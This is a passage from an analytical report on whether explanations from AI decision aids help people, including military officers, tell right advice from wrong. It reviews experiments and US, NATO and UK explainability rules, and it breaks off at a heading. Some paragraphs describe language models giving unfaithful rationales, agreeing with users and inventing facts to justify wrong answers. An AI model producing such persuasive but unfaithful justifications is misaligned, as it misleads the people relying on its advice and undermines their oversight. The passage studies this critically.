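People rarely verify what colleagues tell them, yet explanations between people seem to help. In *Explanations*, Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024) asked people in the United States 15 financial questions, such as whether savings that earn 2.5 per cent will buy more after a year of 3 per cent inflation. The 466 speakers with valid responses recorded more than 6,900 spoken explanations. They could earn a bonus if a listener answered correctly, so they had no motive to mislead. Another 1,103 people answered each question, then learned a speaker's answer, usually with the spoken explanation, and answered again.

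Listeners who were wrong adopted a speaker's right answer 42.8 per cent of the time after learning only the answer, and 55.8 per cent of the time after also hearing the explanation. Listeners who were right switched to a speaker's wrong answer about 23 per cent of the time, with or without the explanation.

In Khanna and colleagues' study, by contrast, GPT-4o's explanations made medical students more willing to adopt its correct diagnoses but also more willing to abandon their own correct ones. The tasks and measures are too different for an exact comparison, but only the spoken explanations produced a gain without an accompanying loss.

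Hearing the explanation didn't protect listeners from a speaker's mistakes, so even that gain would not reassure an officer worried about approving a bad plan. Explanations also improved overall accuracy only modestly. It rose by 4.1 points when listeners learned only the answer and by 7.5 when they heard the explanation. Graeber and colleagues first described the improvement from explanations as strong, but in the abstract of a newer version, Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2026), they write that explanations "somewhat" improve average accuracy.

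The one-sided gain came mainly from what the speakers said rather than their tone of voice, since about three-fifths of the benefit remained when people read transcripts instead of listening. Listeners who could learn something heard a sound argument 56 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for listeners at risk of being misled. A larger part of the difference, about 60 per cent, came from what Graeber and colleagues call richness, which they measured by having GPT-4 score how detailed, comprehensive, logically structured and nuanced each explanation was. Explanations of right answers scored much higher, presumably because people who don't understand a question have little to say about it.

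A language model can write a detailed, well-structured and nuanced defence of almost anything, as the near-identical ratings in Kim and colleagues' experiment suggest. If rich explanations are no longer more likely to be true, readers who respond to richness will accept more right advice and more wrong advice, as the medical students did. This is an inference, since Graeber and colleagues tested only human speakers. They do caution that richer explanations may not be more truthful when the speaker wants to persuade, and give conspiracy theories as an example. The same might apply to a staff officer arguing for a favourite plan.

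### Reasons that leave out the cause

When readers can't rely on such cues, they can still examine the reasons, but this helps only if the reasons include whatever went wrong. If the bridge is in the planning aid's rationale, the officer can call the engineers and ask about the floods. A diligent officer who checks a rationale that covers only woodland and surprise can't find the error there, and may find every sentence true and approve the plan with more confidence than someone who never read the rationale.

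*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to expect such omissions when a language model explains its own answer. The model has no access to the process that produced the answer, and it writes the explanation the same way it writes everything else. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer. Models also tend to agree with their users and invent facts, so they can produce a coherent justification for a wrong answer. Turpin and colleagues questioned the faithfulness of these explanations in 2023, and Chen and colleagues, among others, investigated it in 2025. The paper also reports that two 2026 studies, one by Palta and colleagues and one by Fan and colleagues, found that a model's explanation often persuades people even when its answer is wrong.

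Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that the usual tests of faithfulness suit language models. A model may give different answers and explanations for the same prompt, and removing a comma can change its answer.

They conclude that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, whereas Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to individual decisions. The disagreement mostly disappears once we separate questions whose answers can be checked from those whose answers can't. A person can check that a highlighted path through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall, however the software found it. But an officer can't check a prediction of the enemy's intentions and has only the model's argument to go on. If the model could have written an equally good argument for the opposite prediction, its argument is very little evidence for this one. Faithfulness therefore matters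 most when the conclusion is hardest to check, which is unfortunately also when an officer has the most use for advice.

### A case where written reasons worked

The best evidence that written reasons can help comes from Cohen and colleagues' second task, which used logic questions from US law school admissions tests. Eighty university students with backgrounds in science and technology each answered ten difficult questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six and wrong on four. The students were split into four groups of 20. One group saw only the AI's answer, another also saw its stated probability for each option, a third saw reasons written by experts, and the fourth saw reasons written by the AI.

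Cohen and colleagues report agreement with right answers (H) and "recovery", the share of the AI's errors on which the student chose the right answer. All figures are percentages.

| Shown with the answer | Agreement with right answers | Recovery from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| Experts' reasons | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
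| AI's reasons | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

The AI was right 60 per cent of the time, and only the students who read its reasons did better. They agreed with the AI more often and also caught more of its errors. If the reasons had only made the AI more persuasive, the students would have caught fewer.

A student can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one, so recovery can be lower than 100 per cent minus F. With the AI's reasons, F was therefore at most 52.5 per cent, so d' was at least 1.17. To match that d', students who saw only the answer would have had to accept fewer than 20 per cent of the AI's wrong answers while accepting 62.5 per cent of its right ones. That seems very unlikely, given that they got only 27.5 per cent of these questions right.

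But the experiment is small, with only 80 judgements behind each recovery rate. The 20-point advantage over the bare answer has a 95 per cent range of about 5 to 35 points, even assuming every judgement is independent. The 11-point advantage over the experts' reasons could be due to chance. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy. One is probably a copying error, although their separate comparisons between groups support the gain in accuracy. No group worked without AI, so we don't know how well these students would have done alone. Even with the best display, the students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

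The results on visual puzzles were quite different. In the 100-student experiment that Cohen and colleagues first described as a "persuasion paradox", students who read a language model's reasons agreed with 84.2 per cent of its right answers but caught only about one in six of its mistakes, though that low rate may be due to chance. All the groups with AI advice were far more accurate than the group without it, but no kind of explanation was detectably better than the answer alone.

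Verifiability and the effort of checking explain this contrast better than an impression of competence does. A logic question contains everything the reader needs, and the reasons are in the same language as the question, so a student can compare them with the passage line by line. To use a written explanation of a visual puzzle, the student has to turn words back into shapes. The written directions in the maze studies required the same translation and were equally useless. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but can't confirm it, because the two tasks also used different AI models and prompts.

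The prompts may have mattered a good deal. The researchers asked the model to explain the choice it thought best for the puzzles, but for the logic questions they asked it to comment on all four options and how each related to the argument. So when the AI chose wrongly, a student could still find remarks about the right option in the same text. This comparison may have helped students more than the reasons for the recommended answer did, but the experiment didn't separate the two effects.

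Choosing a river crossing is less like answering a logic question than it might seem on the screen. The staff officer can check whether the aid's three paragraphs are consistent with each other and with the map, and clear reasons about every route would make that easier. But the choice depends on the condition of a bridge that nobody has inspected since the floods, which the officer can't learn by reading more carefully.

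## What experiments with military tasks and personnel show

Almost everyone in the experiments so far was a civilian making a civilian judgement. Soldiers have different training, more at stake and often less time, so explanations might affect them differently. Researchers have studied military tasks for more than 25 years, but the experiments that varied how much of its reasoning an aid displayed mostly used students, and most experiments with military personnel used aids that gave no reasons.

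### The camouflaged soldier

The hidden-soldier experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues described in 2001 used about 200 photographs of Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma, and roughly half of them showed a soldier. The student participants knew that the software detector was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on their group, and could take as long as they liked to answer.

The students' error rate was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, so Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that overreliance was the bigger problem, however reliable the detector was. A student was more likely to make a mistake on a photograph the detector got wrong, but the total number of mistakes also depends on how often the detector is wrong. If the same rates held for the best detector, a student would make about 5 mistakes on the 20 photographs it got wrong and 23 on the 180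 it got right. With the worst detector, the figures would be about 22 and 16. An officer with a good aid could therefore be prone to overreliance and still make more mistakes through underreliance.

By contrast, students who judged each photograph and rated their confidence before seeing the detector's answer relied on the detector too little. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each right answer on ten photographs picked at random. Among those who had just learned that the detector had made far fewer mistakes than they had, 81 per cent still chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67 per cent of students ignored a detector that had made half as many mistakes as they had.

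Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to the order of events, because people who have already answered cannot use the detector as a shortcut. But the experiments also measured different things, and someone might follow the detector on most photographs yet refuse to stake their pay on it. *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (U.S. Army, 2019) describes underuse in later Army research too.

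The detector in these experiments gave a verdict without an explanation. In three further studies with the Fort Sill photographs, reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) told some students why the detector might err. At first, students considered the detector trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable detector unless they knew why it might err. Knowing this increased their trust and reliance, even when the detector didn't deserve their trust.

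This explanation was about the detector in general, not any particular photograph. It could still have improved discrimination if it had led people to doubt the detector in the specific conditions that caused its mistakes. But a rise in reliance that occurs whether or not it is warranted looks much more like a lower acceptance threshold than better discrimination. Perhaps a mistake is less alarming once someone has explained it. A headquarters would probably brief its officers on a new planning aid's weaknesses as a precaution, and these studies suggest the briefing could make the officers more forgiving of the aid.

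### Routing a convoy

Giving reasons for individual recommendations worked better in an experiment with RoboLeader, a software agent that helps one person manage a team of vehicles. Sixty people aged 18 to 32, recruited at a US university, each guided a convoy of two ground vehicles and a drone through a simulated city. They also watched for armed people and answered messages from command. RoboLeader proposed 18 route changes over three missions, 12 of them right and 6 wrong. The map and the messages gave every participant enough information to choose the right route without RoboLeader's help.

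One group saw only a notice that RoboLeader recommended a change of path. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third group also saw the age of the report behind that reason, such as one hour. The acceptance rates in the table, in per cent, are calculated from the average number of mistakes in each group, and d' and c from those rates.

| Shown with the recommendation | H | F | d' | c | Average trust score |
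|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3 | 54.2 | 1.40 | −0.80 | 58.6 |
| Reason | 91.3 | 19.0 | 2.23 | −0.24 | 54.4 |
| Reason and age of report | 93.3 | 44.2 | 1.65 | −0.68 | 61.6 |

When the advice came with a reason a few words long, people accepted less than a fifth of the wrong advice, down from more than half, and almost as much of the right advice as before. This is the clearest case in a military task of an explanation helping people tell right advice from wrong. The drop in acceptance of wrong advice was clearly statistically significant. The rise in right decisions, from 14.1 to 15.7 out of 18, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). With 20 people in a group, the size of both effects is uncertain.

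The reason probably worked because participants could check it. In each mission, two of the messages gave grounds for overruling RoboLeader. A participant who read that the change was meant to avoid fog knew which fact to look for in the messages and on the map. Without the reason, the participant first had to work out what might have prompted the change.

Adding the age of the report undid most of the improvement. The researchers suggest that it created ambiguity, which people resolved by deferring to the agent. This is a problem for the planning aid, because the staff officer needs to know when the bridge was last inspected. However, an hour-old report of fog may or may not still be accurate, while an inspection from before a flood is clearly out of date. Showing the date may help only if the display also mentions a relevant event since then, such as the flood.

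The group that made the best decisions gave its system the lowest ratings for trust and usability. A buyer who chose among the three displays using these ratings would have rejected the one that led to the best decisions.

### Choosing an uncrewed vehicle

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a larger experiment with a less reassuring result. 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. They had to compare the vehicles on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover them, weight each criterion as stated, and adjust for conditions along the path, such as rain. A recommender that was right 75 per cent of the time advised them. They had 25 seconds to decide, and learned after each mission whether they and the recommender had been right.

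Each participant completed 100 missions with each of two displays. The researchers designed both after consulting Australian defence officials. The sparse display was a table with taller rows for the criteria that carried more weight. The fuller display also marked the better vehicle on each criterion and showed bar graphs of the scores the recommender had calculated. Above the bars, the display showed the conditions the recommender had taken into account and the amount it had added or subtracted for each.

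The fuller display showed the recommender's mistakes. When it had failed to account for rain on a vehicle's path, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not above the bar. When it had miscalculated the effect of the rain, the number was wrong. The researchers also put harmless mistakes into a tenth of the correct recommendations, so that students would not reject advice whenever they saw a mistake.

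With the fuller display, students accepted more right recommendations, decided faster, found the work easier and trusted the recommender more. Their d' rose, so the title is accurate. But they rejected wrong recommendations no more often, and c moved towards agreement. Palod and colleagues found a similar effect when they showed participants a reasoning trace, as H rose and F did not change. The fuller display showed the flaw in a wrong recommendation, but it would not have helped an officer who was worried about approving a flawed plan.

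The two experiments differ in too many ways to say for certain why a reason exposed errors in one and not in the other, but the effort of checking is a likely cause. A convoy participant had one claim to check, whereas a student choosing a vehicle had to compare three graphs with the symbols on a map, sometimes find a wrong number, and then decide whether it changed the answer. The bars let students see quickly why the recommended vehicle was ahead, but it still took work to find out when it shouldn't have been.

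Other studies of uncrewed vehicles disagree about whether showing people more of an aid's reasoning helps them tell right advice from wrong. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites two studies by Tatasciore and colleagues in which it did, mainly because people accepted more of the right advice, and in which people also became more willing to agree with the aid. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, however, more reasoning made people worse at telling right advice from wrong, and they rejected less of the wrong advice. Studies of experts in more realistic settings, such as nuclear control rooms and ship navigation, have generally found that more reasoning improves performance.

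Half the students also saw whether the recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew these labels meant it was right 90 or 60 per cent of the time, respectively. They accepted more of both its right and wrong advice when it was highly confident. Their d' was about the same at both confidence levels, and overall they did no better than students who saw no confidence information.

This is not very surprising, because advice that is right 60 per cent of the time is still worth following in a choice between two vehicles, unless the person can find a specific fault in it. People can use a low confidence rating to decide where to look harder, but rejecting all such advice would lose them more right answers than it gained. In an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots who saw an aid's confidence were less likely to follow bad advice about ice on the aircraft. Low-confidence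 advice in that experiment was right only a quarter of the time, so the pilots could do well by always rejecting it.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting aid

*Black Box Warfare*, by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, was published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. It reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, far more military participants than in any other study discussed here. The researchers reconstructed the interface and functions of a real military targeting aid and tested the replica in both experiments. Participants decided whether to approve proposed strikes, some suggested by the AI and others by human intelligence officers.

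*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises results showing that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers rather than AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. This difference disappeared when the researchers provided more detailed information. They found no evidence of automation bias.

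The people in this experiment were more cautious about a proposal when it came from software. This finding helps correct legal and ethical writing on the subject, much of which, as Shereshevsky points out, assumes without evidence that commanders will defer to a machine. The experiment is the best evidence of algorithm aversion among serving personnel.

The comparison doesn't rule out automation bias, though. Suppose an officer approves 80 per cent of human proposals and 70 per cent of the AI's without examining any of them. The officer prefers human advice but still lets the AI's output replace their own assessment of the evidence. The comparison also can't show which approval rate was closer to the right one. If the proposals were otherwise identical, people either trusted the AI too little or trusted the human officers too much.

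#### Whether the added information informed anyone

According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations. Testing whether the evaluation was also more accurate would have required some proposals that were objectively wrong, such as a strike on a misidentified building. No such proposals are mentioned in the abstract, Shereshevsky's essay or the web page for the project, Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. The web page describes the plan as an experimental survey on whether people defer more to intelligence from AI or from human analysts. The reported outcome is how willing people were to approve strikes, which isn't enough to calculate H or F.

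The added information doesn't seem to have been randomly assigned either. Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) is a blog post that reprints the abstract. A commenter there, citing figures in the full paper, wrote that both experiments compared AI with human analysts and that the second added three points of source data to the strike scenarios. If so, the claim that more data closed the gap rests on a comparison between two experiments, which may have differed in their participants or in other ways. A blog comment is weak evidence, but neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay contradicts it.

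A hypothetical example shows why approval rates alone can't settle the matter. Suppose an AI aid proposes 100 strikes, of which 80 are sound and 20 are mistaken. Participants approve half of each kind, 50 in total, but approve 60 when the same proposals come from human officers. Showing participants source data raises their approvals of the AI's proposals to 60, which closes the gap.

| | Sound strikes approved | Mistaken strikes approved | Total approved |
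|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| After, if the data inform | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| After, if the data only persuade | 48 | 12 | 60 |

An experiment that recorded only approvals would show the same result in both cases, even though the data prevented seven mistaken strikes in one and caused two more in the other.

The gap could also have closed because source data made participants warier of proposals from human officers. Approval of those proposals would then have fallen towards the AI's level without anybody trusting the AI more. Approval also depends on how willing a person is to strike at all. The same commenter reports that approval was higher among men, conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary. An explanation might change how people see the target as well as what they think of the advice.

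Shereshevsky calls this a single study with clear limitations and asks for caution. Readers can rely a fair amount on the finding about the source of a proposal, but a procurement officer should not cite the finding about added information as proof that explanations produce calibrated trust.

### Cadets who could check the answer

Kahn and colleagues included wrong advice in their experiment, which compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. In each of ten rounds, they identified an aircraft under time pressure. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendations were randomly right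 or wrong.

None of the nine conditions gave a reason for an identification. Eight varied the source of the advice, whether the advice was right, and whether the source was described as extensively tested or still being tested. In the ninth, participants received no recommendation. The experiment therefore can't show how explanations affect cadets, but it provides a baseline for how they respond to wrong advice without explanations.

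The main analysis used the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent of cases and civilians in 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are better calibrated than civilians, and that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias in both groups.

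The conclusion about cadets holds up, but the percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they got it, because they are shares of all cases, including those where the advice was right. In a separate analysis of only the cases with wrong advice, the rates adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

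The figure for algorithm aversion is doubtful. According to the paper, the analysis covered only cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Advice that is right or wrong at random should contradict a yes-or-no answer about half the time, yet the cadets' total of 516 cases almost equals the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them, makes 519). The civilians' total has the same problem. Many of the people counted as rejecting right advice had therefore probably given the right answer already. Some cadets no doubt did reject good advice, but the experiment doesn't show that the true rate is anywhere near 44 per cent.

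The cadets' education at West Point may not explain their resistance to wrong advice. In practice rounds with no time limit, cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and civilians 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Someone who can recognise the aircraft can reject a wrong answer without any training in AI. The separate analysis allowed for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. Also, the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had far more experience of AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove military education made the difference.

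Cadets switched answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the source had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still being tested, while civilians switched about equally often either way. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of justified confidence, and in service it would be sensible. In the experiment, however, the tested source was no more likely to be right. The statement about testing nearly doubled the cadets' switching but gave them no help in identifying the aircraft in the picture. It was a general reason to believe the source, much like the 2003 explanation of why the Fort Sill detector might err.

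Cadets and civilians scored nearly the same on a questionnaire about trust in AI, averaging 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though one group followed wrong advice twice as often as the other.

Australian officer cadets seem to have paid even less attention to an aid. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 cadets to operate a simulated remote weapon. Each cadet watched 12 short films of a stranger approaching or passing friendly troops, and could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some films had labels that imitated object-recognition software and named, correctly or incorrectly, what the stranger was carrying or wearing, while others had no labels. The labels did not significantly change how often cadets made the right decision.

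Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets preferred to trust their own eyes, or that the briefing discouraged them from relying on the labels by warning that they could be wrong. If the briefing was the cause, it had the opposite effect to the explanation at Fort Sill. A bare warning gives people a reason to doubt the aid, but explaining why it errs may also give them a reason to excuse its errors. With 81 participants, though, the margins of error are wide enough that the labels could have had a moderate effect in either direction.

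### Intelligence professionals and a triage exercise

Experienced professionals may be able to use an AI's explanations without relying on its advice more. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a National Intelligence University study, found that they were more accurate when the AI's recommendations were more explainable. They were also more accurate, and disliked the AI less, when they could choose how much explanation to see, whichever level they chose. They reported relying on the AI's advice more when it explained more, but their actual reliance did not increase.

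If accuracy rises while people follow the advice no more often than before, they must be getting better at choosing which advice to follow. These professionals would then be an example of improved discrimination. This inference holds only if reliance really stayed level, rather than rising by too little for the experiment to detect. Hood also found that people who did not consider themselves experts accepted more recommendations when the AI varied how it presented them, although the variation had nothing to do with the quality of the advice.

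*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In simulated medical triage, 263 civilians without medical training compared their own decisions with an AI's. The AI's explanations were on the screen, behind a button or absent. People trusted the AI more when it made the same decision they did. Trust was somewhat lower without explanations, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Explanations mattered most to people who already agreed with the AI.

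The study measured trust, not reliance, and the DARPA programme behind it deliberately concerns decisions with no right answer, so it can't show whether explanations misled anyone. In planning, though, an officer who already prefers the northern route may find the aid's three paragraphs supporting it especially convincing. The only effect might be that the officer skips a further check, such as telephoning the engineers, and counting changed answers would not reveal that.

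### The trial nobody has published

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which military officers work on a planning problem with written rationales and advice that the researchers know is wrong. Marusich and colleagues tested rationales from a language model, but on civilian judgements. The cadets received wrong advice without any reasons for it, and although the Israeli personnel received reasons of a kind, nobody has described any of the targets as wrong.

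The closest experiment to a planning trial is a 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy, described by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which pilots had to revise a flight plan in the air. Many pilots who received a poor plan from an aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan. The aid affected their search before they accepted or rejected a plan. A planning staff with the same habit might never work out the southern crossing in enough detail to discover that it was better. H and F would show that the staff accepted a bad plan, but not that they had stopped looking for a good one. The experiment does not show whether a persuasive rationale would shorten the search further.

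More recent planning trials have mostly measured how well the software performs. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that in a US Air Force experiment using a complex scenario with several services, the best of several AI tools produced courses of action faster than military professionals and with fewer errors. This is a strong argument for using the tool, but it is little evidence of whether an officer would catch the remaining errors, which may be harder to catch when the aid is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

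The Air Force experiment suggests that the missing trial is feasible. Someone had to find the errors in the AI's courses of action to count them, so plans with known faults already exist. Researchers could give officers a mix of these plans and sound ones, and attach the software's written reasons to half of the plans.

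## What military rules ask for, and whether they could make overreliance worse

Governments wrote their rules on explainable military AI without waiting for such a trial. A rule requiring a planning aid to justify every recommendation would mandate the kind of display that, in several experiments, led people to accept more wrong advice. None of the main texts contains such a rule. They mostly require documents, audits, trained people and readable controls, but their wording is loose enough that a developer might try to satisfy them with a few paragraphs of fluent prose.

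### The American rules

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. One of them, "traceable", requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. It also requires methods, data sources and documents that they can audit. A planning aid could satisfy this principle while showing the staff officer only a route, if engineers could inspect its data and the officer had learned how it ranks plans.

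Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets more detailed rules for weapons. It requires their technologies and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". "Explainable by" means that people must be able to explain the technology, not that the technology must explain itself. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, notes that this wording was new in the 2023 version. He connects it with the spread of deep learning, whose workings are often opaque, and with the ethical principles.

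The directive also requires that the interface be easy for trained operators to understand. It must show the system's status, make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A well-designed instrument panel could meet all these requirements without giving reasons for what the system does.

The directive covers only weapons, so it doesn't apply to an aid that only recommends a river crossing, although the ethical principles do. Its scope may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS would like the whole chain of software that leads to a strike to count as a weapon system. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous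 weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a senator asked how the new version would guard against the risks of targeting recommendations from decision aids.

The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised text seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide. The ethical principles still stand. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by Congress's audit office, describes them as the basis of the department's approach to "Responsible AI". It says the department's 2022 plan for this approach was meant to foster trust and accuracy, overcome hesitancy and so speed up adoption. A display that only persuades users to trust the AI would serve most of those aims without improving accuracy.

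### NATO, Britain and the international texts

NATO adopted a principle of "explainability and traceability" in 2021 and kept it in its revised 2024 AI strategy. Under it, AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures. The text is mostly about people reviewing the aid, although the principle's name suggests an aid that explains itself.

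Britain comes closest to requiring a reason for each recommendation. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires the relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and an output could well be a single recommendation. Designers must provide the means for this understanding. But the policy also accepts that some machine learning is hard to explain fully, and allows auditors to examine either the system or its outputs. In November 2024, the ministry issued JSP 936, a directive on putting its principles into practice.

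By October 2024, nearly 60 countries supported the Political Declaration on military AI, which is not legally binding. It calls for documentation that defence personnel can audit and, as Kahn and colleagues point out, for training so that people who use military AI or approve its use understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias.

Kahn and colleagues also quote a May 2025 draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, under which states would, as far as possible, "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. Unlike the other texts, this clause specifies a result and lets states choose how to achieve it. If showing the software's reasons made automation bias worse, adding that display would work against the clause, even if it made the software seem more transparent. The draft had no legal force, and anyone citing it, or the NATO and British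 texts, in a contract should check for later versions.

| Text | Documents or audit | Trained users | Readable interface | A reason with every recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US "traceable" principle | Yes | Users must understand the technology | Not mentioned | No |
| US Directive 3000.09 (weapons only) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| NATO principle | Yes | Not mentioned | Applications must be "understandable" | No |
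| UK policy | Yes | Yes | Designers must build in ways to understand the system | Not explicitly, but outputs must be understood |
| Political Declaration | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| UN draft clause on automation bias | Left open | Left open | Left open | No |

The experiments compared aids that gave reasons with aids that didn't, so they directly test only a requirement to give reasons, which none of these texts clearly includes. They are not an argument against documentation or audits.

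### What DARPA hoped for and found

DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme in 2017 to build AI that explains itself. In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019) quotes the programme's aim of letting future soldiers "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their artificial partners. The word "appropriately" rules out trust that rises regardless of whether the advice is right. One paper from the programme, which Kovite also quotes, called it unethical to simplify a description of a complex system to increase trust if users can't understand the limits of the simplification.

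The programme ended in 2021. David Gunning, who had started it, and three colleagues summed up the results that year in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program*. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases, but only if the task was hard enough for people to need help. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people perform worse.

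These results are encouraging for someone designing a particular display, but they don't support putting reasons beside every recommendation. Users' preference for explanations also isn't evidence that the explanations work.

### From a rule to an accepted error

The worry that explainability rules could backfire can be set out as an argument:

1. A developer can satisfy an explainability rule by displaying reasons with each recommendation.
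2. The cheapest reasons to display are fluent rationales written by a language model.
3. Fluent rationales make people accept more wrong advice.
4. Officers under time pressure cannot check the rationales.
5. Therefore, officers will accept more errors from an aid that complies with the rule than from one that gives no reasons.

The first premise is a prediction about developers and the officials who approve their work, and there is little direct evidence for it. None of the rules defines "appropriate" understanding, and a written explanation on a screen is much easier to demonstrate than an audit. Oversight is also thin. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, the Pentagon office for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, while GAO counted 378 reported uses of AI across the department.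 Officials also say that AI projects don't always follow the guidelines closely, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

But an office that can't check whether explanations are good may also be unable to make anyone add them. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials are to write "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the ethical principles into practice, and an official who did this properly would not accept a paragraph of prose as proof that a system meets them.

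The premise that explanations take little effort to produce is safer, at least for aids built on language models, which can generate reasons for wrong answers as easily as for right ones. But a route planner that already stores each bridge's load rating and last inspection date could display those facts just as easily. The developer may still prefer prose because it looks better in a demonstration.

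The evidence on whether rationales make people accept more wrong advice is mixed. They did with Kim and colleagues' factual questions and the medical students' diagnoses. But the AI's reasons helped people catch errors in the law school logic questions, and a short reason did the same in the convoy experiment. The evidence for this effect is strongest when the reasons sound good and are hard to check.

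Officers work under pressure. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, software that helps find and select targets, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with twenty people instead of more than two thousand. If both handled the same number of targets, each of the twenty was responsible for a hundred times as many. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, cites a Bloomberg report that US forces struck 1,000 targets with Maven's help on the first day of the war with Iran. A single team approving those targets one at a time, day and night, would have had 86 seconds for each. The real review time may have been longer, because many teams may have shared the work and planners may have chosen targets long before.

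It is less certain that this pressure stops officers from checking. Keating repeats reports that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system for identifying Hamas targets. Kahn and colleagues think the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. An aid can also give officers more time to check. If software drafts a plan in minutes instead of hours, an officer has time to call the engineers about the bridge, unless the commander uses that time to ask for more plans.

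Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would need another assumption, which is that the rule leaves the aid's own accuracy unchanged. If an aid with accuracy p makes N recommendations, then

accepted errors = N × (1 − p) × F

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding reasons to the bare answer raised F, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, from 78.2 to 82.8 per cent. For an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time, accepted errors would rise from 15.6 to 16.6 per 100 recommendations. But if the same rule also required an audit, and the audit led the developer to fix one in ten of the aid's errors, accepted errors would fall to 14.9. In this example, an audit that removed 6 per cent of the errors would be enough to cancel the effect of the added reasons. With the figures for separate explained verdicts in the used-car experiment, where F rose from 56.2 to 64.6 per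 cent, the audit would have to remove 13 per cent.

Nobody has measured how many errors such audits remove, so this calculation can't settle the question. It does show why the first premise matters so much. A developer who documents and audits an aid may offset the harm done by a persuasive display, but one who complies only by adding a rationale does nothing to offset it.

### Two cases from the Iran war

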